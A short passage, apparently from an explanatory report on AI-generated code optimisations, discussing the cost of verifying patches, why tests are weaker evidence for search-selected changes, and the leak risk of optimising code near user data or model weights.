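The effort needed to check patches varies. Lin, Maas and colleagues estimate that generating 10,000 changes with a current Google model would cost about $3,000. They put the extra human and computing load of submitting ECO's changes at less than 0.1% of overall resources. But these are small edits to code that already had tests and owners. At Databricks, writing new kernels has become the easy step, and checking them limits the speed of the search because it requires real GPUs, isolation and repeated runs.

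Passing a test is weaker evidence for a patch found by search than for one written by an engineer, because the search picks its winner from far more versions than a person usually writes. This justifies requiring more evidence than engineers often have when they release their own optimisations, even though, as sceptics can point out, human changes cause serious faults too. The same caution should apply when people choose the best of many automatically tuned versions.

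A shortcut's speed advantage may also disappear. When Anthropic investigated its dropped-word bug, it found that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow, and switched to that method despite a minor loss of efficiency. Engineers should therefore measure the whole-model gain before they run the other checks, and measure it again when the hardware or compiler changes.

A patch to code that can reach users' data or the model's weights could leak them, and the damage from a leak doesn't depend on the size of the speedup. A failed scheduling rule, by contrast, can waste roughly the capacity it was supposed to save. Even a saving of $5.3 million a year may not justify the risk of a leak, so a company can reasonably decide to leave that code unoptimised.
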